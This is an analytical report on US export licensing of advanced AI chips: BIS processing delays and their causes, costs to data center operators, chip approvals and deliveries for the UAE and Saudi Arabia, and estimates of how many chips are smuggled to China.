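| BIS, cited by CSIS | Fiscal 2023 | All goods | Average of 38 days |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 2024 | All goods | Average of 60 days |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 2025 | All goods, about 30,500 applications | Average of 62 days |
| SIA, cited by TTNews | First half of 2025 | Older and advanced chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | Average of 76 days |
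| CSIS | January–March 2026 | 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in semiconductors | 56% report averages above 180 days |
| Zheng | July 2026 (published in August) | 31 companies in several industries, mainly on sales to China | 66% have had applications pending for three months or more |
| Nvidia, cited by Freedom Bunker | From December 2025 | H200 chips for China | "More than half a year" |

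Most of the increase in the official average came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The average rose by 22 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024, and by two more in 2025. But the average covers everything from firearms to supercomputers, and BIS gives no median and no breakdown by product or country. An average of 62 days could mean that nearly every application takes about two months, or that four in five take 30 days and the rest take 190.

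The average also covers only applications that BIS has processed, so one that has been waiting for a year does not affect it until BIS decides. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), current and former officials say approvals have ground to a halt, with tens of thousands of applications stuck. The official figures suggest a much smaller backlog. At 30,500 applications a year and an average of 62 days each, only about 5,200 would be pending at any one time. Either the officials overstated the backlog, or a great many applications were still undecided and therefore not counted in the average.

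SIA's 76 days is twice the official average for 2023, but the two figures cover different goods, so chip licensing did not necessarily take twice as long as before. The first half of 2025 was also unusual because, according to TTNews, officials told licensing staff to suspend all processing soon after the new administration took office, and the pause was still in effect in March.

SIA's figure is also not specific to AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* applies it to them, but an AI chip going to a Japanese or British company normally needs no license. A person familiar with BIS's operations similarly said of SIA's complaint that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. That account omits Chinese-owned buyers, which the headquarters test covers.

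In a CSIS survey, companies reported much longer average times. A third of respondents reported more than 300 days, and only 22% were within the 90-day limit. The sample is small. The percentages fit 27 answers, so the 56% above 180 days were apparently 15 companies. CSIS distributed the survey through three industry associations, including SIA, and acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The survey also counted each company once, while BIS averages over applications, so a company with a few difficult cases counts as much in the survey as one with hundreds of routine ones.

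China explains part of the difference. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for those that did not, though there were only seven of the latter. CSIS could not separate applications for China from those for allied countries.

The US-China Business Council's survey concentrates on China, so it is even less informative about other destinations. In the survey, 31% of the companies reported having applications pending for one to two years, though a single such application is enough to put a company in that group. More than half of the companies surveyed said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before the current administration.

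Judging by the surveys, many technology exporters probably wait far longer than the official average. None of the figures gives the typical wait for AI chips going to Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) would fill most of this gap by requiring BIS to report averages and medians every quarter by country and product classification. The bill also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018's goal of generally processing applications within 30 days. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it, according to the committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*.

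### Why reviews take so long

BIS's headcount fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024. Export Administration, the unit that handles licenses, has lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people. TTNews reports that at least 15 licensing officers have left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once.

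The number of applications also fell, by 15% between 2024 and 2025 according to the person familiar with BIS, so the caseload per employee may have changed little. The loss of experience probably matters more, because few people can judge what a cluster of a given size could do. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS lacked staff with enough knowledge of semiconductors.

BIS's workforce planning was inadequate even before the departures began. GAO reviewed the bureau's resources from fiscal 2013 to 2024 and found that it had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). That may help explain why the average had already reached 60 days in 2024.

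Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions but only 38 more in Export Administration. Those 38 would be engineers and technical experts, whose assessments would also support enforcement cases.

Kessler may be a bottleneck. Several people told Bloomberg that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. One current and two former BIS employees say in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, an NPR report from August 2026, that he personally screens all applications for fear of a wrong decision. At 30,500 applications a year, he would have to screen about 120 per working day, which would take ten hours at five minutes each.

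Kessler has a computer system to speed up these checks, so he presumably spends much less time on most applications, but his review can still hold up a case after the other departments have agreed. Several companies told CSIS that their applications, mainly for China, seemed to be stuck at final approval. Kessler reportedly tells companies that complain about delays to call him. That may help a large chipmaker with one urgent order, but it does little for an exporter who does not know whom to ask. Some companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS to learn the status of an application.

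Negotiated conditions matter more for AI chips than for most other goods. An official can approve a routine shipment of industrial equipment on standard terms, but large chip orders raise questions about physical security, inspections and the data center's customers, and in the Gulf also about investment in the United States. The buyer, its government and several US departments may have to agree on the conditions. The 90-day clock can stop while the applicant considers them, so such a case can take most of a year without breaching the limit.

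Officials also need to know what the government wants. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and is a co-author of the CSIS survey, told NPR that BIS's leaders were unsure whether to put national security or American sales first. She dates the confusion to Trump's October 2025 meeting with Xi Jinping, but it must have started earlier. In August 2025 officials were already calling the backlog the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, and in September The Wire China's sources blamed trade talks for pushing export controls aside.

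These causes reinforce each other. An experienced officer with clear instructions can settle a routine case alone, but a new officer without them will pass it up to Kessler, who has more than a hundred others to look at that day. For large orders of AI chips, unclear policy and negotiated conditions are probably the main causes, since senior officials would want to see those applications even if the bureau were fully staffed. The evidence is mostly anonymous testimony and complaints from companies. The House bill would require BIS to count the applications waiting at each internal stage, from receipt to final validation, which would show whether they are waiting for an officer to review them or for a senior official to sign off.

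The administration denies there is a problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes 62 days as "significantly less than the 90-day statutory benchmark" and about the same as in 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. It also says that the Biden administration rubber-stamped applications, granting more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. A White House spokesman called the bureau's approach "nimble and hands-on." The person familiar with BIS accepted that the administration had taken more control over licensing but denied that this had caused a backlog. The person also said the accounts of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's involvement in individual licenses were false.

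This reply is partly right, because a slower review can be a better one, and a bureau that had been approving sales to Huawei too easily should take more time over them. But more careful review of those sales does not explain long waits for buyers in allied countries who are not on any list. The 90-day limit applies to each application, so an average of 62 days does not show that BIS is meeting it. The shutdown came in the last quarter of 2025, too late to affect SIA's figure for the first half.

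### What a delay costs

The difference between SIA's figure of 76 days and the official 2023 figure of 38 days is 38 days, which can serve as a rough measure of extra delay. For an order of 10,000 chips, a 38-day delay means 380,000 chip-days of lost computing. If the chips would otherwise have run for five years, that is 2% of their total of about 18.3 million chip-days.

This assumes that the chips go out of use on a fixed date, for instance because newer models make them uneconomic. If they run for five years regardless of when they start, the operator gets the same amount of computing, but later. However, the lost days come at the beginning, when a chip can earn the most. If its rental price falls by 30% a year, the first 38 days account for about 4% of its five-year revenue.

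If a license application takes 180 days instead of 38, the extra wait uses up nearly 8% of a chip's five-year life. If it takes 300 days, the extra wait uses up 14%.

Missing a contract date can cost a data center operator more than the idle time does. An operator often needs a customer and a loan before it can order chips on this scale. The customer may be free to leave if the service does not start by a certain day, and the lender may release the next payment only once the chips are running. If the lender withdraws, the project may not go ahead. Suppose the license arrives 38 days late, the customer leaves, and the operator finds another at a price 10% lower for the full five years. The lower price costs the operator almost five times as much as the idle chips.

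While the delivery is delayed, the operator may be paying for an empty building, its staff and a power connection. In the CSIS survey, 42% of respondents reported costs from holding inventory and 12% reported penalties for late delivery. These figures are not specific to AI chips.

Licensing delays are harder to manage when their length is uncertain. A seller who knows that a license takes 76 days can apply 76 days earlier and promise a realistic delivery date. If the license could take anywhere from two to ten months, the seller has to choose between a late date that discourages customers and an early one it may miss. In the CSIS survey, 85% of respondents said they now allow for licensing delays when planning sales.

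### When something else is late

A license delays a delivery only if it arrives after everything else is ready. Suppose an operator orders chips that the manufacturer can deliver in 200 days, for a building that will have power in 240. If the seller applies at once and gets the license in 76 days, the license causes no delay. If the license takes 300 days, the project starts 60 days late. The project would have waited 240 days anyway, so counting all 300 as delay would overstate the license's effect fivefold.

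The license review and the wait for chips overlap only if the manufacturer reserves chips for an order that has no license yet. When chips are scarce, it may prefer a customer who can take them immediately. If the order joins the queue only after the license is granted, the chips arrive after 276 days and the project is 36 days late.

Licensing was only the first obstacle to delivering H200 chips to China. Chip companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips there between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 880,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, which draws on records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Very few of these had been shipped by July, when Kessler told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August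 ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received about 10,000 each, which together is about 2% of the number approved and 0.6% of the number requested. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200 but still had no chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they had held off buying because of guidance from the Chinese government. In April, Tom's Hardware had instead suggested that delays at BIS explained the lack of sales.

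When Beijing began to let some chips in, it wanted most of them to stay in Hong Kong, where data centers did not have enough power capacity for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, 100,000 H200s, the most one company could buy, would need about 125 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centers have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts. Nvidia was reportedly holding some 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, which would have needed 625 megawatts.

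## What happened to chip deliveries to the Gulf?

The Gulf is the best-documented case of the slow progress from a political announcement to a working data center. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and energy, and both want to become large suppliers of AI computing. The large figures given for their projects, such as 500,000 chips a year, are mostly plans or upper limits. BIS has announced licenses for far fewer chips, and the number delivered is not public.

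### Two slow years

When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its license requirement in October 2023, both countries fell under it because they were on the missile technology list. Microsoft needed a license for its own data centers in the UAE, just as G42 did. G42 is Abu Dhabi's leading AI company and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

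The US was slow to license chip exports to the Gulf, but it did approve some. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials were holding back approvals for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security of AI projects there. Microsoft, which said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, announced in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under earlier licenses. The A100 is an older chip with a TPP of about 5,000, so this was roughly as much computing power as 6,800 H100s.

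Nobody can say how many chips the two countries would have bought without the requirement, partly because their largest projects did not exist yet. G42 chose the land for its main campus only in June 2025.

### The May 2025 framework

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a 26-square-kilometer site near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of $30 billion. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) warns that people often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE.

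The figure of 500,000 chips dates from the same period. i24NEWS's Arabic-language report *واشنطن تزود الإمارات بأحدث رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes an understanding that lets the UAE import up to that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. This was a ceiling, and nobody had ordered that many chips. The number does not appear in the Commerce Department's later announcement of licenses or in the July 2026 rule for the UAE.

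The UAE could not have used its full annual allowance of 500,000 chips at once either. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans up to 84 megawatts of capacity in a program of about 27,000 chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). At that rate of about 3 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips would need nearly 1.6 gigawatts (GW). That is more than four times the average power used by all of the UAE's data centers in 2025, which was 0.34 GW, or about 3 terawatt-hours over the year.

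The first licenses followed in the autumn. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved Nvidia sales to the UAE under the framework after the Emiratis made firm plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. This fits the dollar-for-dollar condition that Tom's Hardware described. Microsoft said it had received licenses in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s.

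### From approval to delivery

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) notes that the Saudi crown prince was in Washington at the time. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, of which the approval covered about 6%.

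Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* calls the approval a significant shift from the Biden administration's restrictions. G42 (2025) described it as a move "from planning to deployment".

But the terms of the approvals were apparently not yet settled. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions. The announcement of an approval therefore does not reliably indicate when a supplier could ship.

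The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the first delivery on May 8, 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). He gave no quantity. Ata, in *Al Otaiba*, links the chips to the November approval and reports that the UAE expected more in the following months. This must have been the first delivery under the new partnership rather than the first to the UAE, since Microsoft already had chips in the country.

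The delivery came up to 170 days after the approval. BIS may have caused part of that wait by negotiating conditions, but the Stargate UAE campus was not ready for chips any earlier. Khazna, which is building the data centers, took about a year from the project's announcement to enclose two 100 MW buildings, so chips delivered in December 2025 would have had to go to another site. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, may also have disrupted transport. The license was probably not the last requirement to be met for Stargate UAE, though it may have been for existing data centers with spare room.

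### How much is running

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 500,000 chips a year; a 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 600,000 Nvidia chips; a 500 MW data center with Elon Musk's company xAI |
| Licensed | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 in November 2025, plus earlier licenses for Microsoft and others; no license needed for G42 since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for Humain in November 2025 |
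| Delivered | First batch under the partnership by May 8, 2026; quantity not public | Quantity not public |
| Running | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE due in 2026, with no confirmed start as of late October | First part of an 84 MW program due from late 2026; present capacity unclear |

In February 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that by the summer the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 MW every quarter (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026). In May the ambassador expected the first 200 MW "very soon". In August a Khazna executive, Greg Jasmin, said that the company was on track to hand over capacity to customers within the year and that the war had not delayed delivery of the site (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October The National reported that the start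 was still expected in 2026 but that it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

Even if the 200 MW start on time, they will provide only a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the campus's. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for about 64,000 chips, so the 35,000 that BIS approved for G42 would use just over half of it.

Humain's program is smaller still, at 27,000 chips. That is within the limit of the November 2025 license and less than 5% of the 600,000 chips Humain said it would buy. Large-scale installation is to begin only in mid-2027. The license limits what Humain can buy in the long run, but the company does not yet have firm plans to use the full allowance, at least in this program.

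Electricity supply will limit the later phases in the UAE. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers did in 2025, and the whole 5 GW campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. State-backed companies are building a solar and battery project that will supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, as well as a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. The other 3 GW would have to come from elsewhere.

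### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS took the UAE off the missile technology list and moved it into Country Group A:5. It kept the license requirement for AI chips but exempted recipients that it names in the Federal Register:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
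- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The final recipient and every end user have to be on the list, but the buyer does not. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, could therefore pay for chips that go to an OpenAI data center. MGX needs a license to get chips for itself, and BIS has said it intends to review such applications favorably.

According to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), the rule gives the UAE wider access to license exceptions for most goods, and these exceptions come with conditions. The listed recipients need no license for AI chips. Some press reports missed this distinction and described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as license-free.

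The rule sets no limit on quantity, so G42, which had approval for 35,000 GB300-equivalents, may now import as many chips as it can buy. If Stargate UAE has fallen behind since July, licensing of G42's chips is unlikely to be the reason. BIS expected only about 50 fewer license applications a year, out of some 30,500, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

#### The April deadline

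BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 6, 2027, and if they do not, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS has not explained what becoming a US company involves. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. She thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the exemption than to restructure the companies.

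The deadline already affects orders. If G42 orders chips in early December 2026 and the manufacturer needs 200 days, they will be ready in late June 2027. G42 may need a license by then, so the supplier has to decide whether to build the chips before it knows if one will be required. G42 also has a reason to bring in as many chips as possible before April, even if some go unused until a building is ready.

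Any company can apply for a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department reviews ordinary license applications for AI chips, but BIS did not give it a role in these decisions. One approval can replace any number of licenses, so the government may examine a large buyer less thoroughly than it would a single shipment.

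### What the November 2026 rule requires

When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the license requirement for the UAE and the exemption for preapproved recipients, as Holland & Knight explain. The UAE requirement needed a new legal basis because in July BIS had based it on the worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, which it was enforcing only for certain countries and buyers. Without a separate provision for the UAE, the rescission would have freed most buyers there from needing a license.

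The exemption for American companies is narrower in the UAE, where it covers only the eight companies on the list, than in Malaysia. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, and the November rule restored the license requirement for its country group, according to Morrison Foerster.

| Recipient and place | License needed on account of the destination? |
|---|---|
| Emirati defense ministry | No |
| Emirati state-owned company | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list |
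| G42 or Core42 in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | No |
| American company not on the list, in the UAE | Yes |
| The same American company in Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports monthly |
| Humain or Microsoft in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

Companies on the list still face limits on Chinese customers. Suppose Core42 rents the equivalent of 800 H100s in one data center to a Chinese company. That exceeds the threshold of 12 million TPP, so suppliers need a license to send more chips to that data center. The same would apply to Microsoft because, as WilmerHale points out, the control has no exception for data centers that American companies operate.

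### What Washington asked for and what it received

The UAE's two main commitments in return for chips were to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The November 2025 approvals added security and reporting conditions.

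The ambassador puts Emirati investment in the United States at $1 trillion so far, with another $1.4 trillion committed over the next decade and more than 30 deals in the past year (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). BIS also cites more than $1 trillion in the July rule. These totals include energy, manufacturing and other sectors, and some of the investment would have happened without the chips. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) describes investment in American data centers, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy.

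Individual Emirati projects in the United States are easier to check. Core42 is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, for a total of 80 MW, compared with 200 MW in the first part of Stargate UAE. Core42 also raised $550 million from HSBC in June. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Under a dollar-for-dollar condition, Stargate UAE alone would require $30 billion of investment in the United States. Emirati investors may well have invested that much, but the public figures do not link investments to particular licenses.

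The United States seems to have asked only the companies that receive the chips to separate from China, not the whole economy. G42 has divested from Huawei, Park told EnterpriseAM, but the Emirati state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China. In Saudi Arabia, Washington approved Humain's chips even though Huawei has run a cloud service there since September 2023. This approach is easier to enforce than separating the whole economy, but it leaves Chinese technology firms with a presence near the projects.

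The UAE has set up what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight. BIS has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities against illegal purchasing networks. Neither government has shown publicly how well these measures work. Even less is known about safeguards for Humain, and Park says it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement.

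**Support in the war.** In the July rule, BIS says that the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, but does not describe that role. The UAE cannot have given this support in exchange for the 2025 approvals, because the war began three months after the last of them. The support may well have helped the UAE get its new status in July. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the change to the country's growing importance in Washington's Iran policy and to new sales for American companies.

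The United States therefore received some investment, a partial break with Huawei, and wartime support that was not part of the original deal. It is harder to judge how much of this resulted from the chips, because the UAE was already a close military partner with large holdings in the United States and had its own commercial reasons to prefer Nvidia's products.

### Objections to the approvals

#### World Liberty Financial

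Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. Before the November 2026 elections, they said they would investigate if they won control of Congress. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

Humain received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, which suggests that the Emirati stake was not necessary for that decision. The comparison is less useful for explaining the July rule, which favored only the UAE. BIS gave military and commercial reasons that would be enough to explain the rule, but only records of how officials reached the decision could show whether those were the real reasons.

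Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, does not expect an investigation to reverse American policy, because cloud companies and Gulf governments now depend on each other. He may be right, but whether the president's family had an improper interest in the approvals is a separate question.

#### Iranian attacks

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, AWS said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's armed forces published a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

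The UAE is revising the plan for the campus. The first phase is to go ahead with added protection, while the rest will probably become a network of smaller sites across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, air defenses and duplicate power and cooling systems. Each additional site needs its own grid connection, and training a large model works best when the chips are close together, so the new design will probably cost more per unit of useful computing. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or timing.

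G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Khazna says all its existing data centers kept running through the war. Soliman points to Ukraine, which has built computing infrastructure under constant Russian attack. This shows that construction can continue during a war, but it is less reassuring about keeping scarce chips in a place Iran has already threatened, when they could have gone to Norway or Texas.

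BIS gave the UAE easier access to chips four months after the strikes, so it did not treat the risk of attack as decisive. Park calls the question of whether exposure to attack should affect chip access "a valid point of argument and debate". A missile that destroys 10,000 chips removes computing power that American companies were counting on, though it does not help China build a model.

#### Weak guarantees

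The public does not know what security conditions the November 2025 approvals contained. It also does not know what G42 would have to do to become American. Park expects this "gray area" to last as long as the United States sees a commercial benefit and no evidence of risk. A deadline puts little pressure on G42 if BIS can extend the exemption with a notice.

The guarantees have some force. G42 and Core42 lose their exemption automatically unless BIS renews it, so the burden is on them to stay in its favor, and BIS can refuse renewal without proving a violation. The rules on Chinese customers also apply to them throughout. But there is no public evidence of inspections or reports, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement is strict or lenient.

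### A Saudi license and an Emirati status

The two countries started from almost the same position in November 2025. Since then, the UAE's access has been written into the regulations, while Saudi Arabia's depends on licenses for particular goods and users. BIS can revoke a license, and Park says that Saudi Arabia's "may be ephemeral". Once Humain has used up its allowance of 35,000 chips, it has to apply again and wait for another review, whereas G42 can, for now, place another order without doing so.

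Park suggests several reasons for the difference. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status only India shares. Saudi Arabia, like Qatar, is a Major Non-NATO Ally. American officials can also see more of how the UAE enforces its controls. Concerns about China probably do not explain the difference, since Congress has raised them about both countries.

Timing may have played a part, though Park advises caution. The UAE agreed on its framework in May 2025 and waited 14 months for the July rule. Saudi Arabia signed its own memorandum on AI six months after the UAE's agreement, so an equally long wait would end in January 2027. Nothing in the July rule suggests that BIS is planning this.

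The approvals may also serve as a model for other governments. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes them as a regulatory precedent and part of a wider "compute diplomacy". So far, the precedent favors the few countries that can offer bases and very large investments.

The Emirati status is also less secure than it looks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, effective the same day, and could withdraw the status in the same way. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the bureau may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls. A license holder risks losing its license over its own conduct, but Microsoft's and G42's exemptions could also be weakened if another Emirati company illegally rented computing power to Chinese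 customers and the authorities let it continue.

Politics in Washington could affect both countries. After Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, lawmakers renewed their push to add chip controls to the annual defense bill. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and should survive the change at Nvidia. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, expects the company to honor its contracts but pay more attention to how Gulf customers use the chips.

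## How many chips sent to third countries end up serving China?

The case for restricting sales to third countries depends partly on how much diversion to China there is.

A Chinese company can gain access to a chip sold to a third country in three ways. Smugglers can bring the chip to China, one of the company's foreign subsidiaries can buy it and run it abroad, or the company can rent it from a foreign data center. Renting was generally lawful until BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026. Researchers have mostly studied smuggling, and the best-known figure for subsidiaries comes from one anonymous source.

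### Smuggling

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as 660,000 H100s. That is the median estimate, and the 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports these figures as numbers of chips, but Epoch's estimate of the number of chips is lower because many of them are faster than an H100. Its median is 466,000 chips, with a range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million.

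Epoch started with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. In the larger one, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent servers on to China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia listed at its sites. The remaining ten cases range from six chips to about 10,000.

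Epoch then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks the rate is higher for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. Epoch gives a range for this rate of 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a note.

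A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the share of smuggled chips that comes to light. It assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's typical 20% discount for inaccurate reporting reduces that to roughly 150,000. The true total is then about 190,000 if 80% of smuggled chips come to light, 600,000 if 25% do, and 1.5 million if 10% do.

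Epoch also estimated the number of smuggled chips from dealers' sales inside China, where selling them is legal and dealers look openly for customers. It multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by each dealer's yearly sales (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips), with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then scaled up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Most of these inputs come from journalists. In 2024, for example, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them.

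| Basis of the estimate | Low end (H100-equivalents) | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving lawful supply chains | 180,000 | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 230,000 | 700,000 | 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |

The low end of the combined range is higher than the low end of either estimate behind it, because Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations, which narrows the range. Averaging is reasonable if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, but they draw on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The true figure is therefore somewhat more likely to be below 290,000 than Epoch's range suggests.

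Earlier estimates are similar to Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data patchy and likely unreliable. It estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

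Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The estimated number of chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to much faster Blackwell chips.

Epoch's comparison with lawful supply implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would then provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power at the low end of Epoch's range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end. The median estimate of smuggled chips equals about 3% of the world's stock. Smuggling on this scale would matter a lot to Chinese AI developers but make up a small share of Nvidia's sales, which may help explain why it is hard to detect from the supply side.

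### Chinese subsidiaries and the May 2026 guidance

Chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary runs in Malaysia never enter China and are not in Epoch's estimate. Since late 2023 the headquarters test has required a license for sales to such subsidiaries, but for a year some exporters apparently thought it no longer applied.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the doubt arose. BIS originally put the test in a section of the EAR on end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips, but not for weaker ones, to another section as part of the new worldwide license requirement. After May 2025, the test for a Blackwell was therefore part of a requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce.

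The guidance, dated May 31, 2026, treats the test as still in force because the test predates the AI Diffusion Rule. It also lets data centers keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice.

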